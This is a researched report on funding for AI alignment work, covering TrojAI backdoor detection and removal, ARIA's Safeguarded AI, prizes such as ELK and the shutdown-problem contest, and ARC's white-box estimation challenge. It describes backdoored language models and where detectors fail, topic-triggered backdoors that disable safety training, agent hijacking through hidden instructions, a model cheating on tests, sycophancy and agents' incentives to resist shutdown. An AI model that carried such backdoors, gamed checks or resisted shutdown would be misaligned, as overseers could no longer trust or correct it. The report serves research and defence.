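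Trying every pair of classes can take far too long, so a method called K-Arm works on several classes in turn and gives more time to those where the patch is shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier methods. One round covered object detection, where a model has to find and label several things in a picture. Contractors had ten minutes per model, but some existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours. ODSCAN, by researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, finished in a few minutes by quickly discarding the less promising places to look.

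Text is harder because a program can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel's color. PICCOLO, from the same group, therefore replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them gradually until a few words become more likely than the rest. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of those words, so it doesn't have to recover the whole trigger.

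For large language models, the group switched from looking for the trigger to looking for the planted response. Given the first word of a memorised response, a model assigns unusually high probability to each following word. The group's method, BAIT, therefore tries each word in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to harmless prompts and checks whether the words that follow have unusually high probability.

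The table shows the AUC scores that Reese and colleagues report for ICSI's weight analysis and these inversion methods. A dash means they report no score for that method.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | Text | – | about 0.9 |
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.95 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 0.99 | – |
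| 15 | Text | 0.95 | – |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.95 | – |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – |
| 19 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

These numbers are impressive, but they don't rise steadily, because the rounds covered different tasks and the testers tried to make them harder. Inversion was clearly better in round 13, the only round in the table with both scores. It also did relatively well as the models grew, though it takes much more computing.

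### What the perfect scores left out

The perfect score in round 19, which looks like the programme's greatest success, came from a secret test of only 12 language models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector that misses a third of backdoors would still catch all six about 9% of the time. The testers also included a backdoored model in the round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time.

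An attacker who can try a trigger on thousands of users may not need one that reliable, and might be content with one success in five. So researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, one of the testing laboratories, took four detectors with perfect scores in round 19 and ran them on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied a lot, and the worst detector did about as well as chance. Detectors had done better in an earlier round on question answering, where the same kind of change lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

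NIST also tested whether detectors worked outside the round they were built for. It ran the programs from each of three early image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team did well in its own round and poorly in both of the others. Another team's programs worked on a wider range of models with each round. Moving from images to language was even harder, requiring a lot of new work even where the general idea stayed the same. Some detectors did transfer well, such as an SRI detector for game-playing agents that scored 0.99 in one set of environments and 0.98 in a new set without any adjustment.

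Within a round, some detectors overfitted, picking up quirks of the training models that did not hold elsewhere. In the round that NIST studied most closely, one team's early programs did very well on the published models and badly on the secret ones. A later version did worse on the published models but better on the secret ones. NIST did not find that teams did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so nobody seems to have worked out the secret answers by repeated submission. The isolation and the limits on submissions probably helped prevent this.

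False alarms were a problem throughout, and some of them came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows in fields may come to rely on the grass to recognize them, so a patch of green can fool it even though nobody inserted a trojan. One contractor's method, Ex-Ray, compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes and treats the trigger as natural if it mostly reproduces them. Adding this step raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

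Natural trojans get in the way of security work, but they may be the more interesting discovery for alignment researchers, because misalignment also arises without anyone planting it. Tools built to find sabotage can find some of these accidental faults too. IARPA knew which trojans had been planted, which was its great advantage, but nobody has a list of the natural ones in a model, so nobody can measure what share of them a detector has missed.

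The testers had a related difficulty when they tried to detect backdoors from language models' internal states, because their probes could only be built by someone who already knew the trigger. They ran text with and without the trigger through 40 models and recorded the internal state at each layer. The difference between the average state when the backdoor was active and when it was not gives a direction, and a linear probe measures how far a new state lies along it. Using the best layer for each backdoor, these probes had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for models trained to give the planted response straight after the trigger and 0.865 for models in which it could come later. The testers also tried a sparse autoencoder, which does not need labelled examples, on one backdoored model, but they could not find anything in it that corresponded to the backdoor.

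### Taking a backdoor out

Finding a backdoor is more useful if somebody can then remove it. TrojAI scored removal with a measure called fidelity:

F = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the shares of triggered inputs that cause the bad behaviour before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's scores on ordinary work before and after treatment. If a treatment cuts the trigger's success rate from 80% to 20% and the ordinary score from 60% to 54%, its fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

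Contractors found some clever ways to remove backdoors from models. Selective Amnesia retrains a model on clean data with random labels until it forgets both its original task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correct labels. Another group reconstructed the triggers for backdoors in some text models and used them to train the backdoors away, which cut the triggers' success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

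Teams had little success removing backdoors from large language models. In a December 2024 copy of the leaderboard, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time after treatment. The example program that NIST provided to show teams the required format scored 0.45, with triggers that worked 76% of the time. The two scores are so close partly because some of the test models were clean, and the formula scores a clean model as if its backdoor had been completely removed, so even a program that changes nothing gets full marks on those models. A third entry reduced the trigger rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option general knowledge test, the same as guessing.

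Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors is still an unsolved problem and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean. They are more pessimistic about large language models, which they describe as a security crisis, and say that newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete.

A perfect score was still possible in round 19 because the backdoors in that round paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and BAIT depends on the response being fixed. Other researchers have since made backdoors that are triggered by a whole subject, such as computer science, and switch off a model's safety training. These backdoors have no phrase to reconstruct and no set reply to look for. TrojAI also never tested the largest models, reasoning models or agents.

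Even so, TrojAI did better as a programme than this verdict suggests. IARPA wanted software that could quickly and reliably detect backdoors in finished models, and it more or less got that for small models of a known type. The programme also left behind thousands of models that other researchers can use, although fewer outsiders took part than IARPA had hoped. Because the testers kept looking for the limits of their own results, buyers also now know not to trust a clean scan of a large language model, which is discouraging but still progress.

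IARPA struggled because the field changed faster than its TrojAI programme could. Contractors started with small image classifiers because academics were studying those in 2019. The testers could not begin serious work on language models until Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023. By the time they had built a round of 24 language models, half of them for training, companies were deploying far larger ones. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI seems to be ending too soon, and that other programmes at DARPA and IARPA will continue the work.

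### A gatekeeper for powerful AI

Britain's ARIA had a more ambitious aim. Its Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £59 million, set out in 2024 to let people use powerful AI without having to trust it. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad.

Suppose an AI system is to run part of the electricity grid. Under Dalrymple's plan, people would first write a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves, including any uncertainty about it. They would then write a safety specification, which might forbid the AI from raising the chance of a blackout above a set limit, compared with doing nothing. The AI would have to supply its control program and a proof that the program meets the specification in that world model. A gatekeeper, a fairly simple piece of software, would check the proof and refuse to run any program without a valid one.

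The plan relies on the fact that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For example, if a controller halves the grid's deviation from its proper frequency every second, the square of the deviation falls to a quarter of its value each second, so the deviation can never grow. Somebody had to think of using the square, but anyone can check that it falls. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a Lyapunov function. No person could write one by hand for a real grid controlled by a neural network, but an AI might find one, and the gatekeeper could check it regardless of how the AI found it.

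This would be a strong answer to the problem of a model that hides its intentions, because nobody would need to know them. People would instead have to trust the world model and the specification. If the world model omits something important, such as operators reacting unexpectedly to a price, the grid may fail even though the proof is valid. HACMS had less trouble with this because a helicopter's software is much easier to describe completely than the behaviour of a country's electricity users.

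The programme had three parts. The first was to develop the mathematical languages and tools for writing the models, specifications and proofs. The second, for which ARIA set aside £18 million, was to train AI systems to use those tools. The third was to try out the results in fields such as energy, transport and medicine. Dalrymple hoped a few convincing demonstrations would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers of this kind.

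### ARIA cancels the £18 million award

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the competition for the £18 million. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, explains why. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he had expected, and he now thought that AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to pay for. When he told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible, but the chief executive agreed to it on a call.

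No ordinary grant committee would have moved that fast, and a prize sponsor that cancelled would have broken a promise. The decision was hard on the applicants, who had presumably spent weeks on their proposals. If an agency cancels often, good teams will stop applying.

ARIA moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools and widened their purpose from mainly physical systems, such as power grids, to include checking software and computer chips. For a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall. It would protect connections that often run over the public internet, such as those between a water company's control room and its pumps. ARIA's incoming chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had started HACMS, which was a good precedent for this work.

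Dalrymple has since handed over to Nora Ammann, the programme's former technical specialist and one of the two colleagues in that conversation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change besides the pace of AI: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore focus on what she calls societal resilience, starting with cybersecurity, where AI was making attacks easier and proofs had already worked.

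Ammann argues that AI agents now write code far faster than anyone can check it. Formal verification has always been too slow and expensive for most software because the effort needed to prove a program correct grew so quickly with its size. That may change if AI can do the proving as well. ARIA is paying for software that lets many agents work on one large proof at once, and for ways to help people understand what the agents have proved. It is also funding social scientists to study who should decide which risks a specification allows.

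Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027. ARIA was still taking proposals for the cybersecurity work in September 2026, according to its *Funded projects*, so most of the results are yet to come. By then, ARIA had also moved the programme from a group called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. Several of the original theory projects had closed, including one on the learning theory of AI safety, though some may have just finished their work.

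### Good management or a retreat?

On a favourable reading, ARIA did what people want a mission agency to do. It noticed that circumstances had changed, stopped an expensive project before it began, and put the money where it would make more difference. Private companies were spending far more than £18 million on making models better at mathematics and programming. A publicly funded team would probably have spent two years building something that anyone could buy by the time it was ready.

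ARIA also argues that the tools could improve the models themselves. Companies train models to write code that passes tests, and models learn to cheat on the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. A proof has to cover every case, so a proof checker seems much harder to fool, but a model that cannot fake a proof can still look for a weak specification and prove that its code meets that instead. Ammann acknowledges that as proving gets easier, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, and part of ARIA's money goes towards helping people inspect them.

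The unfavourable reading is that ARIA has kept the programme's name and given up its goal. The first version was meant to change how the world deploys powerful AI. The second uses powerful AI to make software more secure, a different problem that already has plenty of commercial interest. The programme was originally meant to make alignment less necessary, but it now relies on others to achieve it. Ammann writes that the benefit her programme gets from AI still "depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and that she will keep watching whether alignment methods hold up as models improve.

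Both readings are partly right, because ARIA made two decisions. Cancelling the award was good management, given the evidence Dalrymple had. Giving up on gatekeepers was a retreat, though perhaps a wise one, since a gatekeeper protects nobody if companies can ignore it, and ARIA can't make them use it. A verified firewall could still count as alignment progress if it stops a misaligned model from breaking into a water company, but it wouldn't stop a model that the company itself had put in control of its systems.

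A more practical criticism is that it will be hard to tell whether the new version has worked. Ammann defines success within the programme's lifetime as producing "credible proof points" and the tools that make them possible, and says she will keep revising what counts as ambitious. Revising it is reasonable when AI is improving so quickly, but her definition of success is not yet the kind of exam described in DARPA's last Heilmeier question. ARIA could set one as HACMS did, by hiring people to attack a system before and after its teams rebuild it.

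### DARPA's next programme and sixty British grants

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a larger effort, led by DARPA, on interpretability, AI control and robustness to attack. This proposal was more specific than the general promises around it because it named an agency with a record in the subject, but it included no budget, date or testable goal.

AICRAFT, a later DARPA-funded project, is far smaller. It pairs alignment researchers with professional engineers for six two-week pilots. Two weeks is enough to find out whether an idea works at all and whether the researchers and engineers can work together, but it is too short for the kind of repeated testing that made TrojAI informative.

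Some alignment researchers would rather not take military money. Methods for making AI do as its operators intend will also make it more useful in weapons, and a researcher may not like the operators' intentions. Others reply that armed forces will use AI anyway, and that an unreliable military AI is more dangerous than a reliable one. Neither side can settle this in general, but the reply is more convincing when the work is published, since everyone can then use it, and when the work is on detecting misbehaviour rather than on obedience.

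Britain has meanwhile been funding alignment research through ordinary grants on a fairly large scale. The Alignment Project, led by the AI Security Institute, announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. Researchers in fields such as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science could propose their own approaches and receive up to £1 million per project. The projects have no common target set by a manager and no shared test run by a laboratory.

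That makes the Alignment Project much harder to judge than TrojAI. After round 13, IARPA could say that one detector had beaten the next best by a wide margin, but nobody will be able to rank a theorem about honest debate between AI systems against an experiment on how people supervise them. A funder who wants to know in 2028 what the 60 grants achieved will have to ask experts to read the papers, and the experts may well disagree.

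But the grants can pay for work that TrojAI's method would have excluded. IARPA could build its test because it knew what a backdoor was and how to plant one. For most of the problems that worry alignment researchers, somebody still has to work out what to put in the test model. Sixty teams with different ideas are more likely to do that than four contractors with the same instructions, and if one succeeds, a programme manager will have something to test.

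## What have prizes for alignment research produced?

Governments paid for programmes and grants, while private donors offered prizes. The prizes began in 2017, when few people worked on alignment full-time and nobody could have written a test for most of its problems, so the first one was just for good ideas.

### Essays on any alignment topic

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, paid for the AI Alignment Prize and had the final say on the winners. Entrants could submit any technical, philosophical or strategic idea, and a blog post was enough. *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reported more than 40 entries in two months. The three had planned to give away $5,000 but gave $15,000 to six people.

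The first prize of $5,000 went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for a post that sorted the failures described by Goodhart's law into several kinds. In one kind, other people exploit a measure for their own ends, which is a risk for prize sponsors. Garrabrant had left the post about 20% finished for months, and he said he would probably not have completed it without the prize. A reader later worked with him to turn it into a paper.

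The second round drew 37 entries and paid another $15,000, according to *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next*. First prize went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper on reinforcement learning. One reader saw no point in rewarding a paper that was already in the works, since the prize was supposed to produce research that would not otherwise exist. A reply from the funder's side pointed out that if winners had to show the prize had caused their work, they would all feel pressure to claim it had. That is a good reason not to require such proof, but a sponsor who doesn't require it can't count the winning entries as the prize's results.

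In the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave $10,000 to two of 12 entrants. The fourth round had ten entries, and its four winners received $20,000. The organisers then closed the prize. The four rounds paid out a total of $60,000, although some summaries list the total as $50,000.

Participation fell by less than the drop from 40 entries to ten suggests. The first two figures count entries, and some people submitted several. The third counts people, and in the fourth round each person could enter only once. Interest still clearly faded, even though the average winnings per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last. In the entry model behind the worked example of a $10 million prize, higher average winnings should attract more people. Another round might have shown that effect, but most of the early entrants probably had not come for the money.

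The organisers gave their reasons for ending the prize in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* and in the discussion below it. The novelty had worn off, and the prize offered little money or prestige. They thought nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. Judging took time, and one organiser found it no fun to run a project that wasn't growing. A reader replied that a year was too short a trial, because people will spend six months developing an idea only if they trust that a prize will still exist when they finish.

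The prize seems to have prompted at least some work, but other readers had stopped paying attention because the winners seemed to be established people who would have done the work anyway. Vanessa Kosoy, a winner in the third round, said that without the prize she would probably not have written her essay on a "learning-theoretic" approach to alignment, or would have written it much later. Alexander Turner, the other winner, was then studying molecule design and had spent five to ten hours a week on his idea, an early attempt to stop AI systems from causing side effects. He won again in the fourth round with a better attempt. He later became an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, though he was already trying to enter the field when he first won.

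### A diamond, a camera and 197 proposals

The Alignment Research Center's prize in early 2022 was much narrower. The Center had published a long report on one problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and offered money for ideas for solving it.

The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky explains the problem in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, using the Center's example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system controls the vault's defences, and people judge its plans by what a camera will show. A plan might keep the diamond safe, or it might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake and tamper with the camera. The system can predict what the camera will show in either case, so it presumably has information about the tampering, and the problem is how to extract that information from it.

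An obvious approach is to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions about the vault, on cases that people can check. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One answers from the system's own information about the vault, while the other gives the answer that a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers are the same whenever people can tell what happened, so more data of this kind can't favor one over the other. Their answers differ when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, and in those cases only the first reporter is useful.

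To win a prize under the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant had to describe a training strategy that survived every counterexample the Center had already published. Suppose an entrant proposed favouring the simplest reporter, on the theory that telling the truth is simpler than imitating a person. One published counterexample was an AI whose model of the world is far more complicated than a person's. Translating that model into human terms could take a longer program than imitating a human observer, so the training would favour the wrong reporter. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if the Center had to think of a new counterexample to defeat it, and could earn $50,000 if defeating it took a new idea.

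This cleverly avoided the difficulty of defining success, because the judges only had to decide whether an attempt failed in a way they already knew about. They still had a lot of discretion, and the Center warned that its rules "aren't fully precise".

The first batch contained 30 proposals from 25 people, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists eight people who shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, the Center had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000–20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. Nobody won a $50,000 prize, and no proposal solved the problem. The Center also gave $11,000 to four people who had suggested strategies before the contest, including David Dalrymple, who later started Safeguarded AI.

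Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people the Center might hire, and it did better at that. Jacob Hilton, one of the first winners, later joined the Center, though he was already an AI researcher at OpenAI. Junior researchers held weekend retreats on the problem, and one who moved to Berkeley to work on it later got a research job at Anthropic. Some of the junior researchers found the report long and dense, and were unsure what would be left to do if somebody solved ELK.

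In 2023 Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, turned the problem into experiments in which a detector has to distinguish real outcomes from tampered measurements. They built on the Center's statement of the problem, which it wrote before it offered any prizes.

### Goals that go astray and agents that resist shutdown

AI Alignment Awards ran two contests on problems that other researchers had already described. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that fits the intended one during training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. The other was how to build a useful AI system that lets people shut it down. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry. They received 118 entries and chose seven winners, who won between $5,000 and $16,000 each and $61,000 in total. Several honourable mentions received $1,000 each.

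In the judges' published comments, John Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 proposal "isn't particularly promising", but he thought its author understood part of the problem unusually well. A sponsor who wants to find promising researchers might pay for such a proposal, but one who wants solutions would not.

The largest award went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an essay on agents' incentives to control whether they are shut down. Being shut down usually changes how well an agent achieves its goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent it or, sometimes, to cause it. Thornley proved that this difficulty affects a wider class of agents than earlier theorems had covered. He then proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, by rewarding them for choosing each about equally often. This lack of preference has to persist even when one option is slightly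 improved. In 2024 he and several colleagues tried this on simple simulated agents, which learned to choose in this way and still pursued their goals effectively. These agents were far simpler than language models, but the work made the essay's proposal testable.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short proof that two attractive rules for such an agent conflict. Under the first rule, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher average payoff. Under the second, if one action pays more than another when shutdown happens and also pays more when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, however the two actions affect the chance of shutdown. The second rule keeps the agent from sacrificing payoff to influence the off switch. Four actions are enough to produce the conflict, as in this example:

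| Action | Chance of shutdown | Payoff if shut down | Payoff if not | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first rule makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D, and the second makes it prefer B to C and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent has no best action. Anyone can check this result, which makes it unusually suitable for a prize. Anyone who proposes a solution to the shutdown problem now has to explain which rule it breaks.

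The prize probably contributed least to the entry with the most obvious practical use. Ethan Perez and three colleagues had used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. This fault is called sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it in April 2025. But the team worked at Anthropic, which had its own reasons to pay for the research, so they would hardly have needed $6,000 to do it.

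In 2023 ALTER, a nonprofit based in Israel, offered $50,000 for a substantial mathematical contribution to the approach Kosoy had set out in her AI Alignment Prize essay. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and four judges would each score every finalist from 0 to 4. If no finalist scored at least 12 out of 16, ALTER would keep the money. A threshold protects a sponsor from paying for weak work but also gives the sponsor a reason to mark harshly, and ALTER did not plan to publish the scores. Kosoy wrote that her main reason for the prize was to hire people who could continue the work with little guidance.

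### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize sought evidence that larger language models do worse than smaller ones on some important tasks. Models generally improve with size, and the organisers thought exceptions might reveal that training was teaching them something harmful. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a grand prize of $100,000 and another $150,000 in smaller prizes. The organisers tested entries on public models and on private ones that contestants could not use, so nobody could win simply by searching the test models for quirks.

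*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that the Inverse Scaling Prize drew 99 submissions over two rounds in 2022, and that 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers gave no second prizes and no grand prize, so they paid out $55,000 of the $250,000 prize pool. *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* explains that they had not found a robust, major problem with long-term relevance that would deserve the grand prize.

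One winning task asked models whether someone had been right to take a bet. Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50. She would gain $85 on average, so she is right to bet even if she loses. The prompt began with worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. Larger models were more likely to learn the wrong rule from these examples and judge the bet by its result.

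This weakness turned out to be easy to fix. *Results from the language model hackathon* reports that four participants raised a model's accuracy on the task from 35% to 81% by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried all 11 tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance kept falling as models got larger on only four of the tasks, while on six it fell and then recovered.

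The organisers were therefore right to withhold the grand prize. After the first round, a reader had already objected that the four winning tasks revealed missing abilities, which larger models might acquire, and had little to do with alignment. A sponsor paying for evidence of a trend could protect itself by holding back half the money until the next generation of models can be tested.

The contest did produce ideas that have outlasted the trends. *Inverse Scaling* identifies four likely causes, including misleading examples like those in the betting task and a tendency to repeat memorised text when the prompt asks for something else. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere extended the work, finding tasks on which models did worse when they reasoned for longer.

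### Prizes for tests, and a puzzle

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran SafeBench, a competition for new tests of AI risks. With money from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, it awarded $250,000, including three first prizes of $50,000 each. The first prizes went in 2025 to Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions; AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions in emails or web pages can hijack an AI agent; and BackdoorLLM, a collection of backdoor attacks on language models.

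SafeBench's winners have had more practical use than those of any other alignment prize. AI companies and government institutes have used two of them, Cybench and AgentDojo, to test new models. But university researchers publish such tests even without prizes, because a popular one brings many citations. Cybench also measures models' ability rather than their inclination. By 2026 the leading models could solve nearly all of its problems, so sponsors of such tests have to expect to replace them every year or two.

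In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released language models with hidden backdoors and challenged the public to find the triggers. As in TrojAI, judging was easy because the sponsor knew the answers. But a contestant, unlike a TrojAI contractor, can find a trigger through patience and a lucky guess, and may learn little that applies to the next model. A sponsor who wanted a general method could require winners to test theirs on a second model before paying them. Without that step, a puzzle is probably better for attracting clever people than for improving detection.

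### Paying for work already done

The Corrigibility Research Fund opened in 2026 with at least $200,000 to spend that year on making AI systems that accept correction. About half was for ordinary grants and half for retroactive prizes. Its manager, the alignment researcher Max Harms, looks for good work himself, so nobody has to apply for a prize. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), excellent work can win more than once, even in later years, so he can pay more as evidence of its value appears.

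Harms began by giving $27,000 to six researchers, partly to learn the process. The fund later awarded another $48,000. It has promised at least $60,000 more in mid-December, according to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*. The second set of awards recognised work on ROGUE, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test, described in *Agents Gone ROGUE*, gives AI agents everyday computer tasks in which finishing the job conflicts with letting people correct or stop them. Most developers would want to know how their agents behave in that situation, so there is a good case for counting the test as alignment progress.

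The obvious weakness is that one person decides. Harms favours a particular theory of corrigibility, and in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* he says that he had never made grants before. He checked his grant judgements against those of Anthropic's model Claude, which might catch a careless mistake but does not replace a second expert. To his credit, he has set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility research. After a reader objected that perfectly obedient AI would help a small group seize power, he also invited arguments that the whole subject is harmful.

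*Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports more than 100 grant applications asking for about $2.5 million in total, and Harms could fund only eight of them, for $132,000. Many researchers evidently needed money in advance, which no retroactive prize provides. Announcing the 2026 prizes in the middle of that year also left little time to begin new work in the hope of winning. The prizes can affect future research only if researchers believe the fund will still be paying in a year or two.

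### Small purses and familiar judges

All these prizes are tiny beside the ones that produced results in other fields.

| Prize | Entries | Paid out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | about 100 | $60,000 |
| ELK | 197 | $274,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | about $66,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | $55,000 |
| SafeBench | – | $250,000 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, to early December 2026 | none needed | $75,000 |

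Prizes for alignment research total about $780,000 over nine years. The Netflix Prize paid more than that, and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered nearly 40 times the alignment total. Government grants are also much larger. UK AISI has put together £27 million for alignment research. Nobody has tried a large alignment prize, so this record doesn't show that prizes cannot work in the field.

The ELK contest paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal received. At $100 an hour, that covers 14 hours of a researcher's time, and Karnofsky expected most entrants to spend over half their time just trying to understand the rules. The average payout was too small to justify leaving a good job to enter.

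More money does not reliably bring more entries, though. Schukraft (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy received 135 essays on AI risk for a contest with first prizes of $50,000, fewer than ELK had received for smaller prizes. In *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, Konwinski (2025) reports that 616 teams entered the first round of a contest that offered $1 million for an open-source AI system that could pass 90% of a set of coding tasks. The ARC Prize attracted even more teams with a smaller grand prize. Both of these contests had automatic scoring, so outsiders could enter without having to guess what judges like. But there are also far more programmers than people who can write about alignment theory, so the scoring may not explain the difference.

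In 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, spent about 16 hours considering whether somebody should offer a prize of up to $1 billion for alignment research. The middle estimate was that a $1 billion prize would attract 175,000 hours of research, at about $5,700 an hour. If a $100 million prize attracted as much work, it would cost $570 an hour, still more than most salaries. The researcher acknowledges that these figures are guesses based on famous mathematics prizes. The larger obstacle was that nobody had a question worth that much whose answer outsiders could recognise.

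Outsiders may also distrust the judges. When AI Alignment Awards announced its panel, a commenter from machine learning could find only one first-author paper at a leading conference by any of the four judges. He thought his colleagues would conclude that the field had plenty of money but couldn't interest a single senior scientist. The organisers replied that they had chosen people who understood the contest's two problems, and that they were not mainly trying to attract established researchers. They added that nobody had yet defined the problems precisely enough to mark entries objectively.

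Both sides had a point. Few people outside the field had thought hard about corrigibility, and a famous professor judging entries without that background might have rewarded polished ones that missed the difficulty. But prizes for work in a form that machine learning researchers already use, such as SafeBench, did attract university teams. To get established researchers to change subject, a sponsor probably needs both a respected judging panel and a problem they would be willing to publish on.

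Defenders of the small prizes can reply that the prizes were really meant to recruit people and clarify problems. The evidence that they clarified problems is fairly good. Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart failures, Snyder's proof and Thornley's theorems all help others see where an idea goes wrong. For recruitment, there are several encouraging stories but no count of how many entrants stayed in the field. The AI Alignment Prize may have put some people off, since one early entrant recalled feeling that the winners' work was too polished to compete with. Another participant concluded that beginners need small, steady rewards and mentors more than a contest.

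Sponsors could measure some of this cheaply by following entrants who narrowly won or narrowly missed. If the winners were much more likely to be working on alignment three years later, the money or recognition had probably helped. The comparison would not capture what the losers gained from entering, so it would be worth asking them about that too.

Recruitment and clearer problems are worth $780,000, but they don't remove the need for judges who already understand the subject. In its next contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026, the Alignment Research Center avoided that need by choosing a problem whose solutions a computer could score.

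## How does one current contest turn an alignment question into a score?

The White-Box Estimation Challenge rewards programs that predict a neural network's average behaviour from its weights. The Alignment Research Center set the problem, and the contest company AIcrowd opened a warm-up round on May 28, 2026. Two rounds with over $150,000 in prizes followed. Most of the prize money depends only on a score calculated by computer. However, the networks have random weights and do nothing useful, and connecting them to a question about safety takes several steps.

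### From a safety question to a random network

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* starts with the question of whether a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Black-box tests, which use only a system's inputs and outputs, could miss this behaviour even if testers staged many situations, because a capable system may recognise a trap and testers are unlikely to hit on a situation that arises once in a billion uses. The Center is therefore interested in white-box methods, which use a model's internal weights.

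To turn this into mathematics, someone has to specify a probability distribution over the situations the system might meet and a rule that labels each response as catastrophic or not. The question is then how probable a catastrophic response is. Sampling is a poor way to estimate that probability when it is small. If it is one in a million, 100,000 samples will contain no catastrophic response about 90% of the time.

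If catastrophic responses count as 1 and all others as 0, the average score is the probability of catastrophe. So a method that can work out a network's average output without running it could, in principle, also work out the probability of a catastrophic response that no tester has seen.

The last step is to replace the trained network with a random one. The Center says that white-box estimation is hard even for tiny trained networks. It is betting that researchers can first develop methods for random weights and then adapt them to each step of training. Training starts from random weights, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on trained ones.

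### The task, and how well sampling does

The contest uses multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. In the warm-up round there were 8 layers of 256 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights and adds up the results. It outputs the sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule called ReLU. In symbols, layer ℓ computes

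h⁽ℓ⁾ = max(W⁽ℓ⁾h⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾, 0)

where W⁽ℓ⁾ is the layer's table of weights and h⁽⁰⁾ is the input. The organisers draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/256, which keeps the signals from growing or dying out. The input is 256 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution.

A contestant's program receives the weights and estimates each neuron's average output over all such inputs. AIcrowd scores the last layer by the mean squared error of the estimates against reference values, so a lower score is better. The reference values come from running each network on a billion random inputs, according to *ground truth*, a page of AIcrowd's contest documentation. The program has a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, and the organisers multiply its error by the share of the budget it uses, counting any share below 10% as 10%. If the program goes over budget on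 a network, they replace its estimates for that network with zeros.

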